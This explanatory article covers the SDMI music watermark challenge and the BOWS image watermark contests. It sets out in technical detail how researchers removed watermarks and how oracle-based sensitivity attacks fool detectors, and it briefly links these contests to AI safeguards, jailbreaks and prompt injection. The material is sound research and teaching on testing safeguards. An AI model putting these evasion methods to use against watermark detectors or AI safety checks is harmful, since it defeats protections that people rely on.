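# What the Broken Music Watermark Challenges Teach About Adversarial Testing of AI Safeguards

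## What is a watermark challenge, and what was the music industry testing?

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a recording, image or text so that a program called a detector can recognise it later. A watermark challenge is a public contest in which the people behind a watermark release marked files and invite strangers to remove the watermark without spoiling the files. The best-known challenge ran for about three weeks in September and October 2000. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record, electronics and software companies, put songs with four different inaudible watermarks on a website. Before the contest closed, a group of academic researchers had removed all four well enough to pass SDMI's own checking program. When they tried to publish their methods, the industry threatened them with legal action.

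### How a watermark works

A CD stores sound as a list of numbers, 44,100 per second for each stereo channel. A program embeds a watermark by changing those numbers slightly, in a pattern that a detector can look for. eWeek's explainer *Marked Music* (2001) lists several kinds of pattern, including a tone that recurs at intervals, a subtle bending of the music, and a simulated room acoustic that shifts in a regular way. A company called Blue Spike removed a few tones in a very narrow band, while its competitor Verance added signals just outside the range of human perception.

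A simple textbook design shows how a program can detect a mark that no listener hears. The embedder generates a secret sequence of plus and minus ones as long as the song, scales it down until it is inaudible, and adds it to the music. The detector multiplies the file by the same sequence, number by number, and averages the results. The music is unrelated to the sequence, so its contributions mostly cancel, while the mark's contributions are all positive and do not. A two-minute clip has about 5.3 million samples per channel, and averaging over that many typically reduces the music's contribution to around 1/2,300 of the music's own level. A mark at 1/500 of the music's level is more than four times as large as that remainder, so the detector finds it easily.

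Designs differ, but detectors generally compare a score with a cut-off. Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, write the rule as g(y) > η, meaning that the detector reports a mark in the file y if the score g(y) is above the threshold η. An attacker only has to lower the score to η or below. The researchers who beat the music marks made the same point in the FAQ to their *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge* (2000), which Axel Horns forwarded to a cryptography mailing list. Breaking a cipher often means reading the secret message, but a watermark attack succeeds once the message is destroyed, even if the attacker never learns its content or location.

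Some watermarks carry a message of many bits, such as the name of a copyright owner, while others carry only a yes or no. The first watermark that SDMI adopted carried very little information. SDMI's executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, told eWeek that it held the number of copies a listener could make but did not identify the author or record company.

### Robust marks, fragile marks and three demands

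A robust watermark is meant to survive processing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001), the research team's paper on the contest, gives compression and small amounts of added noise as examples of what such a mark should withstand. A fragile watermark is meant to break under ordinary processing, so that damage to it shows that somebody has altered the file.

A robust watermark for music has to meet three conflicting demands. The first is that people must not hear it. SDMI used expert listeners, called "golden ears", to judge this. Contests for image watermarks instead use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is easy to compute but only loosely related to what a viewer notices. PSNR measures in decibels how close two pictures are, with higher values meaning a closer match. For ordinary 8-bit images it equals 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average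 squared difference between corresponding pixels. If every pixel is off by one brightness step out of 255, the PSNR is about 48 decibels.

The second demand is that the detector must still find the mark after ordinary handling, such as compressing a song to save space or cropping a photograph. A change like this, made without the watermark in mind, is called a benign transformation. Even compression is hard for a mark to survive, because it saves space largely by discarding sound that people cannot hear, which is where a designer would like to hide the mark. Making the mark stronger helps it survive but also makes it easier to hear.

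The third demand is that the mark survive deliberate attack, in which someone chooses changes that defeat the mark but keep the music worth listening to. An MP3 encoder treats a watermark like any other part of the sound, but an attacker can study the mark, try a change, look at the result and try again. The second and third demands are easy to confuse because "robust" is used for both. SDMI asked in its public invitation for technologies that were "inaudible, robust, and run efficiently on various platforms", and left resistance to attack for the public to test.

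### Why the record companies wanted one

SDMI began at the end of 1998 as a response to MP3, a format that shrinks music files enough to send over the internet connections of the time. Record companies had by then been selling CDs without copy protection for well over a decade. Harvard's *SDMI*, a background page from around 2000, describes how the internet and good compression made them reconsider. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record companies, helped found the consortium. The RIAA's *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2001), a filing from the later court case, describes the companies' worry. Anyone could copy a digital recording endlessly with no loss of quality, services such as Napster spread the copies, and by the time a copyright owner had won a lawsuit, the song was already on many other people's computers. By the RIAA's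 count, more than 180 companies joined SDMI, including makers of the players that any technical remedy would depend on.

In his memoir *Opening Content Protection*, Chiariglione recounts that he argued within SDMI for a legal service as convenient as MP3, and lost. In June 1999, the members agreed on a specification for secure portable players. People already owned billions of unprotected CDs and expected to keep playing them, so a new player could not reject all unprotected music. It needed a way to distinguish new releases, which would follow SDMI's rules, from older music.

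SDMI's answer was to screen songs in two phases. For Phase I, it selected a robust watermark in 1999 from Aris, later part of Verance. Labels would put this mark into new releases, and a player that found no mark would treat the song as old and play it freely. In Phase II, a player that did find the mark would have to determine whether somebody had compressed the song without permission. Chiariglione describes a fragile watermark as one possible way to do this. The labels planned to encrypt the compressed files they sold, so an unencrypted song with a robust mark and a broken fragile one was probably a copy made from a CD.

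| What the player finds | What that indicates | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| No robust mark | Music from before the scheme, or from outside it | Plays it |
| Robust mark, fragile mark intact | A new release that nobody has compressed | Plays it |
| Robust mark, fragile mark damaged | A new release that somebody has compressed | Refuses it |

A customer who bought a new CD could therefore still turn it into MP3s for an old player that didn't check for watermarks, but an SDMI player would reject them. The table also shows two ways to cheat. The first, and the only one the public challenge tested, is to strip out the robust mark so that a new song passes for an old one. The second is to compress the song and then repair the fragile mark.

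### The rules of the SDMI challenge

SDMI called for Phase II proposals in February 2000, received them in June and began a methodical study. In September it decided to let outsiders test the remaining proposals. In his "Open Letter to the Digital Community", dated 6 September and reprinted in BetaNews' *Help Wanted* (2000), Chiariglione wrote, "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them." The tone was more aggressive than the purpose. Chiariglione later explained that security engineers treat a challenge as a normal stage in evaluating a proposed algorithm, when peers attack it to see whether it holds.

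The contest ran from 15 September to 8 October 2000, according to Craver and colleagues. The *First Amended Felten Complaint* (2001), filed in the researchers' later lawsuit and put online by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, gives the release date of the details as about 18 September. The contest included six technologies, labelled A to F, though Chiariglione remembers five. A, B, C and F were watermarks, while D and E were meant to stop people from separating a song from the CD it came on. Technology D, for instance, added a very quiet track, about a twentieth of a second long, that a player could check against the disc's table of contents.

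For each watermark an entrant could download three files, each a clip two minutes long:

- File 1, a song without a watermark;
- File 2, the same song with the watermark;
- File 3, a different song with the watermark.

The task was to make a fourth file that sounded just like File 3 but had no detectable mark. Participants could look for clues by comparing Files 1 and 2, since any difference between them came from the embedding process. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked or supply the programs that embedded and detected them. Craver and colleagues believed that the four marks were candidates for Phase II screening, and the entry terms described them as detectors of compression, but the team could not confirm this from the files.

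Entrants uploaded their altered music files to what SDMI called an oracle, a security term for a detector or judge that outsiders can query but cannot inspect. SDMI's oracles automatically tested whether the mark was gone and the sound quality was good enough, then reported whether the file had passed. They gave no reason for a rejection, so an entrant who failed could not tell whether the mark had survived or the sound quality was too poor. If an attack succeeded, SDMI could ask the entrant how it worked and send more samples to see whether it was repeatable.

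The prize was $10,000 for each technology, shared among everyone who broke it in a distinct way. The prizes totaled $60,000, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Evaluating Hundreds of Submitted Hacks*. Some prominent hackers called for a boycott, but SDMI still received 447 submissions. To collect the money, winners had to sign over the rights to their attack and promise to tell nobody else how it worked. Entrants who declined the money had no further agreement to sign. The Princeton-led team declined it to keep its right to publish.

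Every entrant, paid or not, first had to accept a click-through agreement in which SDMI gave permission to attack these files only during the contest. SDMI also reserved its rights under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against circumventing copy protection, for anything the agreement did not expressly allow. That reservation became important once the researchers had a paper to present.

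### Later contests, and safeguards on AI

Three later contests tested image watermarks in the same way. In Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), which ran from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006, entrants tried to remove the watermark from three images while keeping the PSNR as high as possible. The organisers published the watermarking method halfway through. BOWS-2 ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the Signal Processing Society, and used a new watermark described in *Broken Arrows*. Erasing the Invisible, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested watermarks for AI-generated images and drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, as Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*.

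A watermark on an AI-generated picture is one kind of AI safeguard, a measure against the misuse of an AI system or its output. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and they filter what users type and what the model produces. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards forbid, such as a dangerous request presented as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants text in a web page, email or other material that the AI system will read, so that the system acts against the user's wishes.

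Developers test such safeguards before they rely on them, as SDMI did. The consortium studied its candidates for about three months before giving the public three weeks with them, and all four watermarks then failed their own oracles' test. Checking whether a watermark withstands compression and noise is a real test, and so is checking whether a chatbot refuses every request on a fixed list of harmful ones. But an attacker adapts to the safeguard, which these tests do not do. This raises the question of how well passing them predicts that a safeguard will withstand an attacker.

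## How were the four music watermarks removed?

Craver and colleagues, who worked at Princeton University, Rice University and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, removed all four watermarks. For each watermark, they had only three music files from SDMI and the oracle's results. They found a different attack for each one, mostly by measuring how a marked song differed from the same song without the mark.

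Much of the measuring relied on the Fourier transform, which converts a short stretch of sound into its spectrum, a list of its frequencies with the strength and phase (position in the cycle) of each. An inverse transform turns the spectrum back into sound, so a person can change one band of frequencies without changing the rest of the music.

### Technology A: echoes too short to hear

The natural first step is to subtract the unmarked song from the marked one, sample by sample, and examine the difference. With technology A this revealed little, because the embedding process had slowly shifted the phase of the music, and that distortion obscured everything else. Undoing the distortion alone did not pass the oracle's test, which was one reason the team decided that the distortion was a preliminary step and not the watermark.

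The team then tried dividing instead of subtracting. Their program took one short frame at a time from each file and computed three spectra: X for the unmarked song, Y for the same song with the mark, and Z for the other marked song, the one they had to clean. It then calculated

H = Y / X and R = Z / H.

H is the factor by which the embedder changed each frequency. If a frequency has strength 100 in the unmarked song and 104 in the marked one, H is 1.04 at that frequency, and dividing by H turns a strength of 52 in the third file into 50. The actual values are complex numbers, which hold phase as well as strength, so the same division also reverses shifts in phase. The program turned R back into sound, and SDMI's oracle accepted the result.

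This attack needed very little knowledge of the watermark and, as the team noted, added very little to it. In principle, the division removes a mark cleanly only if the embedder made the same changes at the same moments in both songs. The team could not tell from a pass from the oracle whether the embedder had done this. They plotted H to learn what the mark was.

About 0.3 seconds into the song, H rose and fell in a regular ripple between roughly 8,000 and 16,000 Hz. An echo produces exactly this shape. If a program adds to the music a copy of itself, delayed by d seconds and scaled by a small factor g, the ratio of the new spectrum to the old is

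H(f) = 1 + g·e^(−2πifd).

The delayed copy strengthens the music at some frequencies and partly cancels it at others. The peaks are 1/d apart, where d is the delay, so an echo of one millisecond produces a peak every 1,000 Hz. Technology A's ripple was the sum of two such waves, so there were two echoes, and both changed rapidly.

The team now knew enough to search for a patent, and found a US patent on hiding data in echoes, granted in August 1999 to Aris, the company behind SDMI's Phase I watermark. *Apparatus and method for encoding and decoding information in analog signals*, by Petrovic, Winograd and colleagues, describes a decoder that multiplies the music by a delayed copy of itself and adds up the products over a short interval. An echo with the same delay raises the total if the embedder added it and lowers the total if the embedder subtracted it, so each echo can carry a 0 or a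 1. In one version, the delay also changes over time according to a list, which the inventors call a "delay hopping pattern".

Most of this confirmed what the team had already measured, but it also identified the probable maker and suggested that the delays jumped between fixed values instead of changing continuously. The team therefore looked for stretches of music in which the delay stayed constant. Each of these stretches, or frames, lasted about 882 samples, or a fiftieth of a second. The delays fell into six groups, near 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 milliseconds. The pattern began ten frames into the song and seemed to repeat every 16 frames, about a third of a second. A short repeat makes sense because a detector has to find the mark in any excerpt without knowing where the excerpt starts.

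One run of 16 frames did not match the next perfectly. Some echoes appeared in only one of the two runs, probably because the team's measurements had missed them in the other. Two of the 16 frames seemed to contain one echo instead of two. The team pointed out that if the embedder picked both delays at random from the six, the delays would be the same in about one frame in six, or two to three frames out of 16.

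The team ran a stronger check with a program it called CepstroMatic, which takes the logarithm of a frame's spectrum and applies a second transform. This turns a ripple in the spectrum into a spike at the echo's delay. The team combined four frames that should all have had the same delay if the pattern was right. A clear spike appeared at 33 samples, or 0.75 milliseconds, as predicted.

The embedder added some of technology A's echoes and subtracted others, and these signs did not repeat with the delays. The team thought the signs were at least part of a hidden message but did not decode it. They also could not tell whether the echoes were a robust mark or a fragile one. The band from 8,000 to 16,000 Hz is an odd place for a robust mark, since compression programs discard much of the sound there. There was also activity between about 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, including a single clear echo just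 before the main pattern started, and this might have been a separate robust mark. The division attack worked anyway, because it reversed the changes in every band.

### What the secret design protected

SDMI did not tell the entrants how any of the four marks worked. Security engineers are wary of relying on such secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is easier to replace than a whole design that has become known. Craver and colleagues wrote that the principle is "doubly true when the algorithm is patented".

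Technology A's design had apparently been public for a year, and the team's successful attack did not depend on it. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a design can be public as long as the key stays secret. Here the key seems to have been the hopping pattern. Petrovic and colleagues wrote that keeping the pattern secret makes the hidden signal more secure, and that an authorised decoder needs to know it.

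The team found that key by comparing a marked song with an unmarked one and measuring the delays, and the first second of music was enough. They could not have guessed it by trial and error. Six delays allow 21 pairs, counting those in which both echoes coincide, so if the embedder can choose any pair for each of 16 frames, there are 21¹⁶ possible patterns, more than a billion trillion. Technology A's key could be read from the music, whereas a good cipher does not reveal its key even to someone who has both a message and its encrypted version.

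Keeping the design more secret would probably only have delayed attackers, because any player that checks for a watermark has to contain a detector. The researchers argued in their FAQ, summarised in The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and ‘inherently vulnerable’* (2000), that once players were on sale, people could take them apart to see how the detector worked. They could also play an altered song to see whether an attack had succeeded.

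### Technologies B and C: a gap and a tone

Technology B was much easier to find. The team compared the spectra of matching 1,000-sample stretches of the marked and unmarked songs. The marked song had a notch, a narrow gap in its spectrum, around 2,800 Hz in some stretches and around 3,500 Hz in others. The second marked song had similar notches. These notches resemble eWeek's description of the Blue Spike watermark, which removed a few tones in a narrow band, though Craver and colleagues did not name a maker.

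Their attack filled the notches with random values up to a set size. They could not know what music had been there, but if the detector checks for a gap, any sound of about the right strength will fill it. A second version, with different settings for the position and shape of the notches, also passed the oracle.

For technology C, simply subtracting the unmarked song from the marked one revealed short bursts of sound in a narrow band around 1,350 Hz, so the detector probably relied on something at that frequency. The team defeated the detector in two ways.

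One attack shifted the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter tone, half the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. A quarter tone changes every frequency by about 3% (a factor of 2^(1/24)), so an upward shift would move the bursts from 1,350 Hz to about 1,390 Hz. The bursts are still in the song and just as loud, but no longer at the frequency the detector checks. The other attack used a band-stop filter, which removes a narrow range of frequencies, to cut out everything around 1,350 Hz, including any music there. The oracle accepted both files. The pitch shift is more revealing because it defeated the detector without erasing the signal.

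### Technology F: a slight warp in time

For technology F the team left the spectrum alone and changed the timing. They delayed the music by a small amount that slowly grew and shrank. At t seconds into the song, the delay in seconds was

f(t) = 3(1 − cos 0.602πt)² / 19600.

At 44,100 samples per second, this is 6.75(1 − cos 0.602πt)² samples. After 1.66 seconds, for example, the cosine is −1, so the bracket is 2, its square is 4, and the delay is 27 samples. That is the maximum. The cycle takes about 3.32 seconds:

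| Time into the song (seconds) | 1 − cos 0.602πt | Delay (samples) | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 6.75 | 0.15 |
| 1.66 | 2 | 27 | 0.61 |
| 2.49 | 1 | 6.75 | 0.15 |
| 3.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program for this fits on half a page. It copies the song sample by sample, and each time the delay passes a whole number of samples, it skips a sample or writes one twice. In a cycle of roughly 146,500 samples, it skips fewer than 30 and repeats about as many. Stretching and squeezing the music also changes its pitch, but by less than a seventieth of a semitone. The quarter-tone shift that defeated technology C was nearly forty times larger.

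Craver and colleagues did not explain how technology F's watermark worked, so we can only infer why the attack succeeded. A detector that depends on exact timing would fail in this way. In the textbook design, for instance, a shift of even one sample would pair every number in the secret sequence with the wrong sample, and the detector's score would drop to about that of an unmarked song.

The team reused the delay formula it had devised to undo technology A's phase distortion. Technology A's makers had presumably considered that distortion acceptable to listeners, and the warp was about the same size, so the team expected the altered song to sound at least as good as music carrying technology A's watermark. Versions with other settings and other delay formulas also passed the oracle.

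### What the attacks had in common

For B and C, the team compared a marked song with an unmarked copy, found one regular feature that the detector seemed to rely on, and disturbed it while changing as little else as possible. The attack on F was just as narrow, altering only the timing, but the team got the idea from studying a different mark. For A, the team reversed every difference between the marked and unmarked copies without trying to find which feature mattered.

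Edward Felten, one of the Princeton researchers, calls comparing marked and unmarked copies of a song a "Rosetta Stone" attack in *How Watermarks Fail*, a 2006 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker. According to Felten, the comparison shows where the mark is, which is usually enough to remove it from other files too. Several copies of one song with different marks are almost as useful, because any place where two copies differ must contain part of a watermark. An attacker who has neither can still take apart a device that detects the mark, or use the device as an oracle by testing whether it still detects the mark in altered files.

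On this reasoning, a watermark is safest when the publisher releases only one version of each file, keeps the mark's location secret and never gives the public a detector. A company could use such a mark to look for its own recordings in radio broadcasts. SDMI's plan was weaker because it put a detector in every player.

Although SDMI gave entrants an unmarked copy, Craver and colleagues believed that every part of the challenge gave them less information than a real pirate would have. A pirate could buy a player and as many marked songs as needed, and would not have to stop after three weeks. Unmarked copies would also be easy to get whenever a label added a watermark to an album it had already sold without one. If a label marked a song from its first release, there might be no unmarked copy to compare, and the pirate would have to rely more on the player. In *Analysis of attacks on SDMI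 audio watermarks*, Wu, Craver and colleagues (2001) also criticised the contest's expectations of attackers as unrealistic.

The contest was at least closer to real conditions than most earlier research. Wu and Liu (2003) note in *Attacks on Unknown Data Hiding Algorithms* that most published studies of watermark attacks assume the attacker knows how the mark is embedded and detected. The SDMI entrants had to work this out themselves or attack without knowing.

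A second team, Boeuf and Stern, independently reported defeating all four watermarks and published a detailed analysis of one attack. Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, quotes a summary from Stern's website that describes two of the attacks as "random", one as "directed" and one as "surgical". The published analysis covered the surgical attack, and the pair planned to add the others once they had surgical attacks for those too. The summary does not define these terms, but "random" suggests that two of the marks were removed by changes that were not aimed at any particular feature. If so, an attacker did not always need even a rough understanding of a mark to remove it.

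### What the oracles and the listeners confirmed

SDMI's oracles confirmed by email that the Princeton-led team had beaten all four watermarks. Craver (2000) reported in *SDMI announcement*, a message to a cryptography newsgroup, that the oracles' standard for sound quality was an MP3 at 64 kilobits per second. This is a low standard, since a CD uses about 22 times as much data per second of music. The team repeated their results as often as they could before the deadline, but did not know how the oracles measured quality.

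This kind of automatic check is good evidence that the mark was gone, because it used SDMI's own detector. It is weaker evidence about sound quality, which SDMI also tested with its "golden ears" listeners. Craver and colleagues reported that both attacks on technology C passed the listening test after the contest, but they reported no such result for their attacks on A, B and F.

Press reports from the time give a mixed picture of the listening tests. In October 2000, an unnamed source told Salon that attacks on all four watermarks had passed both the detector and a preliminary round of listening. The Register (2000) quoted the source as saying that each altered sample still sounded better than a 64-kilobit MP3. The later listening tests may have been stricter. An attack on Verance's watermark (probably technology A, based on the patent) failed by two votes to one, according to a Salon report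 that Linux Today excerpted.

SDMI's own count was much lower than the researchers'. *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (BetaNews, 2000) reports Chiariglione's announcement in November that entrants had beaten two of five technologies, and that the judges could not reproduce one of those attacks on other music. The maker of a sixth technology had withdrawn it early on. HITS Daily Double reported that SDMI eventually paid $5,000 each to two entrants, who had both beaten the same technology. These figures do not contradict the oracles' emails, because SDMI applied further tests of sound quality and repeatability in a second round. The Princeton-led team had chosen not to enter that round, in which entrants had no oracle and received no more unmarked music.

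The researchers acknowledged that the question of sound quality was still open. They thought some of their changes did no more damage than the watermarks had. If consumers found those changes too damaging, they wrote in an FAQ quoted by The Register, "they might feel the same way about the watermarks." Craver and colleagues were confident that with more marked music they could reduce the distortion to the level caused by the watermarks. They couldn't demonstrate this because SDMI's permission to work on the files ended with the contest.

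## Why did a watermark that survived heavy damage vanish under a tiny change?

The SDMI entrants had no agreed measure of how much their attacks damaged the music. The first BOWS contest ran the same kind of test on pictures and scored every attack with a public formula. Its organisers, Mauro Barni and Alessandro Piva, describe the rules and results in *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007), from ECRYPT, a European network of cryptography researchers. They hid a mark in three greyscale pictures of a strawberry, a path through a wood and a church, each 512 by 512 pixels. Entrants had to remove the mark from all three while keeping the PSNR, measured against the marked versions, at 30 decibels or more. The entrant with the highest average PSNR won.

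PSNR depends on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and each 10-decibel drop means ten times as much squared error. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a typical pixel is off by about a quarter of a step at 60 decibels, two and a half steps at 40, and 25 steps at 20.

### What the mark survived

In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (2006), Andreas Westfeld, a Dresden researcher who finished the contest with the best score, measured how much of each kind of damage the watermark could survive. For noise, dimming and rotation, he searched for the smallest amount that removed the mark, checking each attempt with the contest's oracle.

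| Change to the marked picture | Least amount that removed the mark | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every pixel | Standard deviation of 26.5 to 37.4 brightness steps | 17.2 to 19.8 |
| Dimming | To between 1.03% and 1.19% of the original brightness | 4.7 to 6.9 |
| Blanking a strip along one edge | 65 to 307 pixels wide | 14.4 to 23.3 |
| Rotation | 0.217 to 0.534 degrees | 22.9 to 28.9 |
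| Sensitivity attack | No pixel changed by more than 4 steps | 57.1 to 60.7 |

Adding enough noise to remove the mark also ruined the pictures. Dimming was even less effective. Just before the mark disappeared, the pictures had only four shades left, all nearly black.

*Applying Informed Coding and Embedding to Design a Robust, High Capacity Watermark*, by Miller, Doërr and Cox, describes the design the organisers used, which explains why dimming did so little. The detector divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to describe each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth shading to fine checks, with a number called a coefficient for the strength of each pattern. It keeps the coefficients for 12 of the coarser patterns in each block, 49,152 in total for a BOWS picture, and finds the hidden message with the highest score for matching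 them. Dimming the picture multiplies every message's score by the same factor, apart from rounding, so the same message still scores highest.

Rotation is different because the detector reads each block from a fixed place. Turning a BOWS picture by 0.217 degrees moves its corners by about 1.4 pixels, and turning it by 0.534 degrees moves them by about 3.4 pixels. Comesaña and Pérez-González note that geometric changes like this often defeat watermarks because the detector is no longer aligned with the picture.

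Viewers would hardly notice such a small rotation, but PSNR penalises it heavily because it compares pixels position by position. When Westfeld shifted the wood picture sideways by one pixel, which is also hard to see, its PSNR fell to 19.84 decibels, while a version with obvious damage to the sky scored 30.83. Rotation alone therefore removed the mark but left the picture below the contest's minimum of 30 decibels.

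The sensitivity attack removed the mark and left about 95% of the pixels unchanged. Removing the mark with random noise took about 10,000 times as much squared error, a difference of roughly 40 decibels. The factor ranged from about 5,600 to 17,500, depending on the picture and the noise pattern.

Removing the mark changed the pictures less than adding it had. The organisers' marked pictures had a PSNR of 42 to 46 decibels relative to the originals, so inserting the mark caused at least ten times as much squared error as the sensitivity attack did.

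### Why direction matters more than strength

If a detector reads a picture as n numbers, the picture is a point in a space with n dimensions. The simplest detector multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and reports a mark if the total is above a threshold η:

g(y) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ > η.

The boundary is flat, so if the squares of the weights add up to 1, a picture with a score of η + m lies exactly m from it. This distance m is the margin. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of its components, so its squared length is the total squared error.

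An attacker who knows the weights can move straight toward the wall by subtracting m·wᵢ from each number. This lowers the score by m with a change of length m, which is the shortest change that can reach the wall.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The squares add up, so the noise has a length of about σ√n. But its positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the change in score is only σ, however large n is. If σ equals m, the score falls by more than m about 16% of the time, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than one standard deviation below its average that often. Stronger noise works more often, but never more than half the time, since half of all noise patterns raise the score.

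The direct attack therefore needs a change of length m, while noise of length m√n still fails five times out of six. The BOWS detector uses n = 49,152 coefficients, so the noise is about 222 times as long as the direct change and has 49,152 times the squared error, or 47 decibels more.

Random noise is inefficient because it moves the picture almost entirely parallel to the wall. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) proves that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. In 49,152 dimensions, they are typically within about a quarter of a degree of perpendicular.

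Spreading a mark over many numbers also makes it useful. In the textbook music watermark, the detector averaged over millions of samples, which cancelled random noise and let it find a signal too faint to hear. But an attacker who knows the pattern can make all the small changes add up, just as the embedder did.

### How the BOWS detector differed from the simple model

Westfeld added noise to all 262,144 pixels, so most of it fell on patterns that don't affect the detector, but all of it lowered the PSNR. For noise of this kind, the model predicts a gap of 54 decibels, but he measured a gap of between 37 and 43.

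One likely reason is that the BOWS detector has many walls. Let a be the list of numbers that represents the correct message, and b the list for a wrong one. Miller and colleagues calculate the distance from a picture c to the wall between the two messages as

R₀ = (a − b)·c / |a − b|,

where the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. The real margin is the smallest R₀ over all the wrong messages. The hidden message in BOWS was five characters long, as Comesaña and Pérez-González discovered, which leaves about a trillion wrong ones. Noise only has to push the picture across one of these walls.

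The noise tests fit this explanation. Westfeld tried three noise patterns on each of three pictures, and all nine removed the mark once the noise was strong enough. With a single flat wall, about half would have pushed the picture away from the wall and failed at any strength. A single wall would also have required stronger noise. His final change to the strawberry picture had a length of about 120. If that was the distance to a single wall, noise would need a standard deviation of about 120 to succeed one time in six, but he needed only 27 to 32. Some of the difference may arise because his attack did not find the shortest way out, in which case the true gap between noise and the best attack is wider than he measured.

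Miller and colleagues designed their watermark to resist noise, assuming that later processing would affect the picture like random noise. Their embedder adjusts a picture until every wrong message it can find is at least a chosen distance away. They tested the result on 2,000 pictures with noise, blurring, brightness changes and compression, and counted the mark as robust if at least 80% of the messages came through intact. It passed at 10% of normal brightness and at a JPEG quality setting of 33 out of 100, where the pictures looked very poor. These changes were all benign, and nobody chose them by studying the detector.

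The BOWS version was probably even tougher. The original tests hid 1,380 bits in each picture and used 12 coefficients for each bit. BOWS hid only five characters, or 40 bits, so it used more than 1,200 coefficients for each bit.

### Finding the direction from yes-or-no answers

Entrants did not know the direction to the nearest wall, but they could find it by querying the oracle. Westfeld used the sensitivity attack, which he credits to a 1997 paper by Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz. Cox later helped design the watermark that BOWS tested.

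The attack relies on the fact that, close to a wall, even a small nudge can change the oracle's answer. It has three steps:

1. Damage the marked picture until the detector can only just find the mark. Westfeld set groups of coefficients to zero until the mark disappeared, then restored just enough to bring it back.
2. Raise one coefficient slightly and ask the oracle whether the mark is still there. Lower it by the same amount and ask again. Do this for many coefficients, noting which nudges remove the mark.
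3. Return to the undamaged marked picture and apply all the successful nudges together, scaled down to the smallest size that still removes the mark.

His first attempt failed at step 2. He tested 4,096 coefficients, raising and lowering each by 20. Raising removed the mark for 801 of them and lowering removed it for 801, but 308 coefficients were in both groups. A single flat wall cannot produce this overlap, because if raising a coefficient lowers the score, lowering it must raise the score.

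Researchers had already proposed randomising a detector's boundary as a defence against this attack, since unreliable answers near the boundary reveal less. Westfeld concluded that the confusion in BOWS probably came from the Viterbi decoder, the part of the detector that searches for the best-matching message. Many boundaries could cause the same confusion without any randomness, because raising a coefficient might tip the detector towards one wrong message while lowering it tips the detector towards another.

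He avoided the problem by starting with a few very large changes. A PSNR of 30 decibels allows a black square of 16 by 16 pixels to turn white, as long as the rest of the picture stays the same. Changing just three coefficients by about 600 each removed the mark from the strawberry picture. The damage was easy to see, but the PSNR was 42.6 decibels.

He then looked for more coefficients to share the work. For each candidate, his program added it to the set and reduced the change to every coefficient until the PSNR was at least as high as before. Only then did it query the oracle. If the mark was still gone, the candidate had helped. The strawberry picture went through these stages:

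| Coefficients changed | Change to each | Total change | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 608.5 | about 1,830 | 42.6 |
| 30 | about 80 | about 2,400 | 49.0 |
| 424 | 5.09 | about 2,160 | 60.7 |

The total change stayed at around 2,000, roughly as the simple model would predict, because the score depends on a sum. The squared error falls when the same total change is spread across more coefficients. A hundred changes of 1 move a sum as far as one change of 100, but with a hundredth of the squared error.

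His average PSNR over the three pictures was 58.07 decibels. Craver and colleagues compared this with the error from digitising a picture. Rounding brightness to whole steps gives about 58.9 decibels by the usual estimate, so the average attack did about as much damage as rounding, and the attack on the strawberry picture did less.

### An attack that needs no knowledge of the mark

Westfeld's attack relied on knowing which coefficients carried the mark. Comesaña and Pérez-González instead used a "blind" version of the sensitivity attack, which works directly on the pixels and requires no knowledge of how the detector works inside. It starts by choosing a random direction and measuring how far the picture must move that way before the mark disappears. It then adjusts the direction slightly at one pixel and measures the distance again. Repeating this for every pixel shows which adjustments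 shorten the distance, and the attack combines them into a better direction. Researchers have since used the same kind of querying against machine-learning classifiers.

One round of this attack removed the mark at 56.3 to 58.2 decibels. A partial round, with measurements for only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels, still gave more than 40 decibels for all three pictures. One of the pair sat on the contest's steering committee, so they did not compete and ran the attack on their own computers instead of the contest's server.

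These tiny changes were themselves fragile. A reviewer copied the attacked pictures out of the paper's PDF, ran the detector on them, and found the watermark again. Comesaña and Pérez-González confirmed this for two of the three pictures. They suspected that copying had slightly blurred the pictures, which weakened the attack's changes more than it weakened the watermark. When they applied a standard noise-reducing filter, the watermark became detectable again in all three. An attack that stops just past the detection boundary can therefore fail if somebody processes the picture afterwards. An attacker can guard against this by going further past the boundary, but this lowers the PSNR.

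### The cost in queries

The sensitivity attack takes many queries. Westfeld used about 100,000 per picture, and each took the oracle about two seconds or more. The organisers had tried to prevent this kind of attack with a daily limit, which they give as 30 uploads and Westfeld gives as 40. At 30 a day, 100,000 queries would take about nine years.

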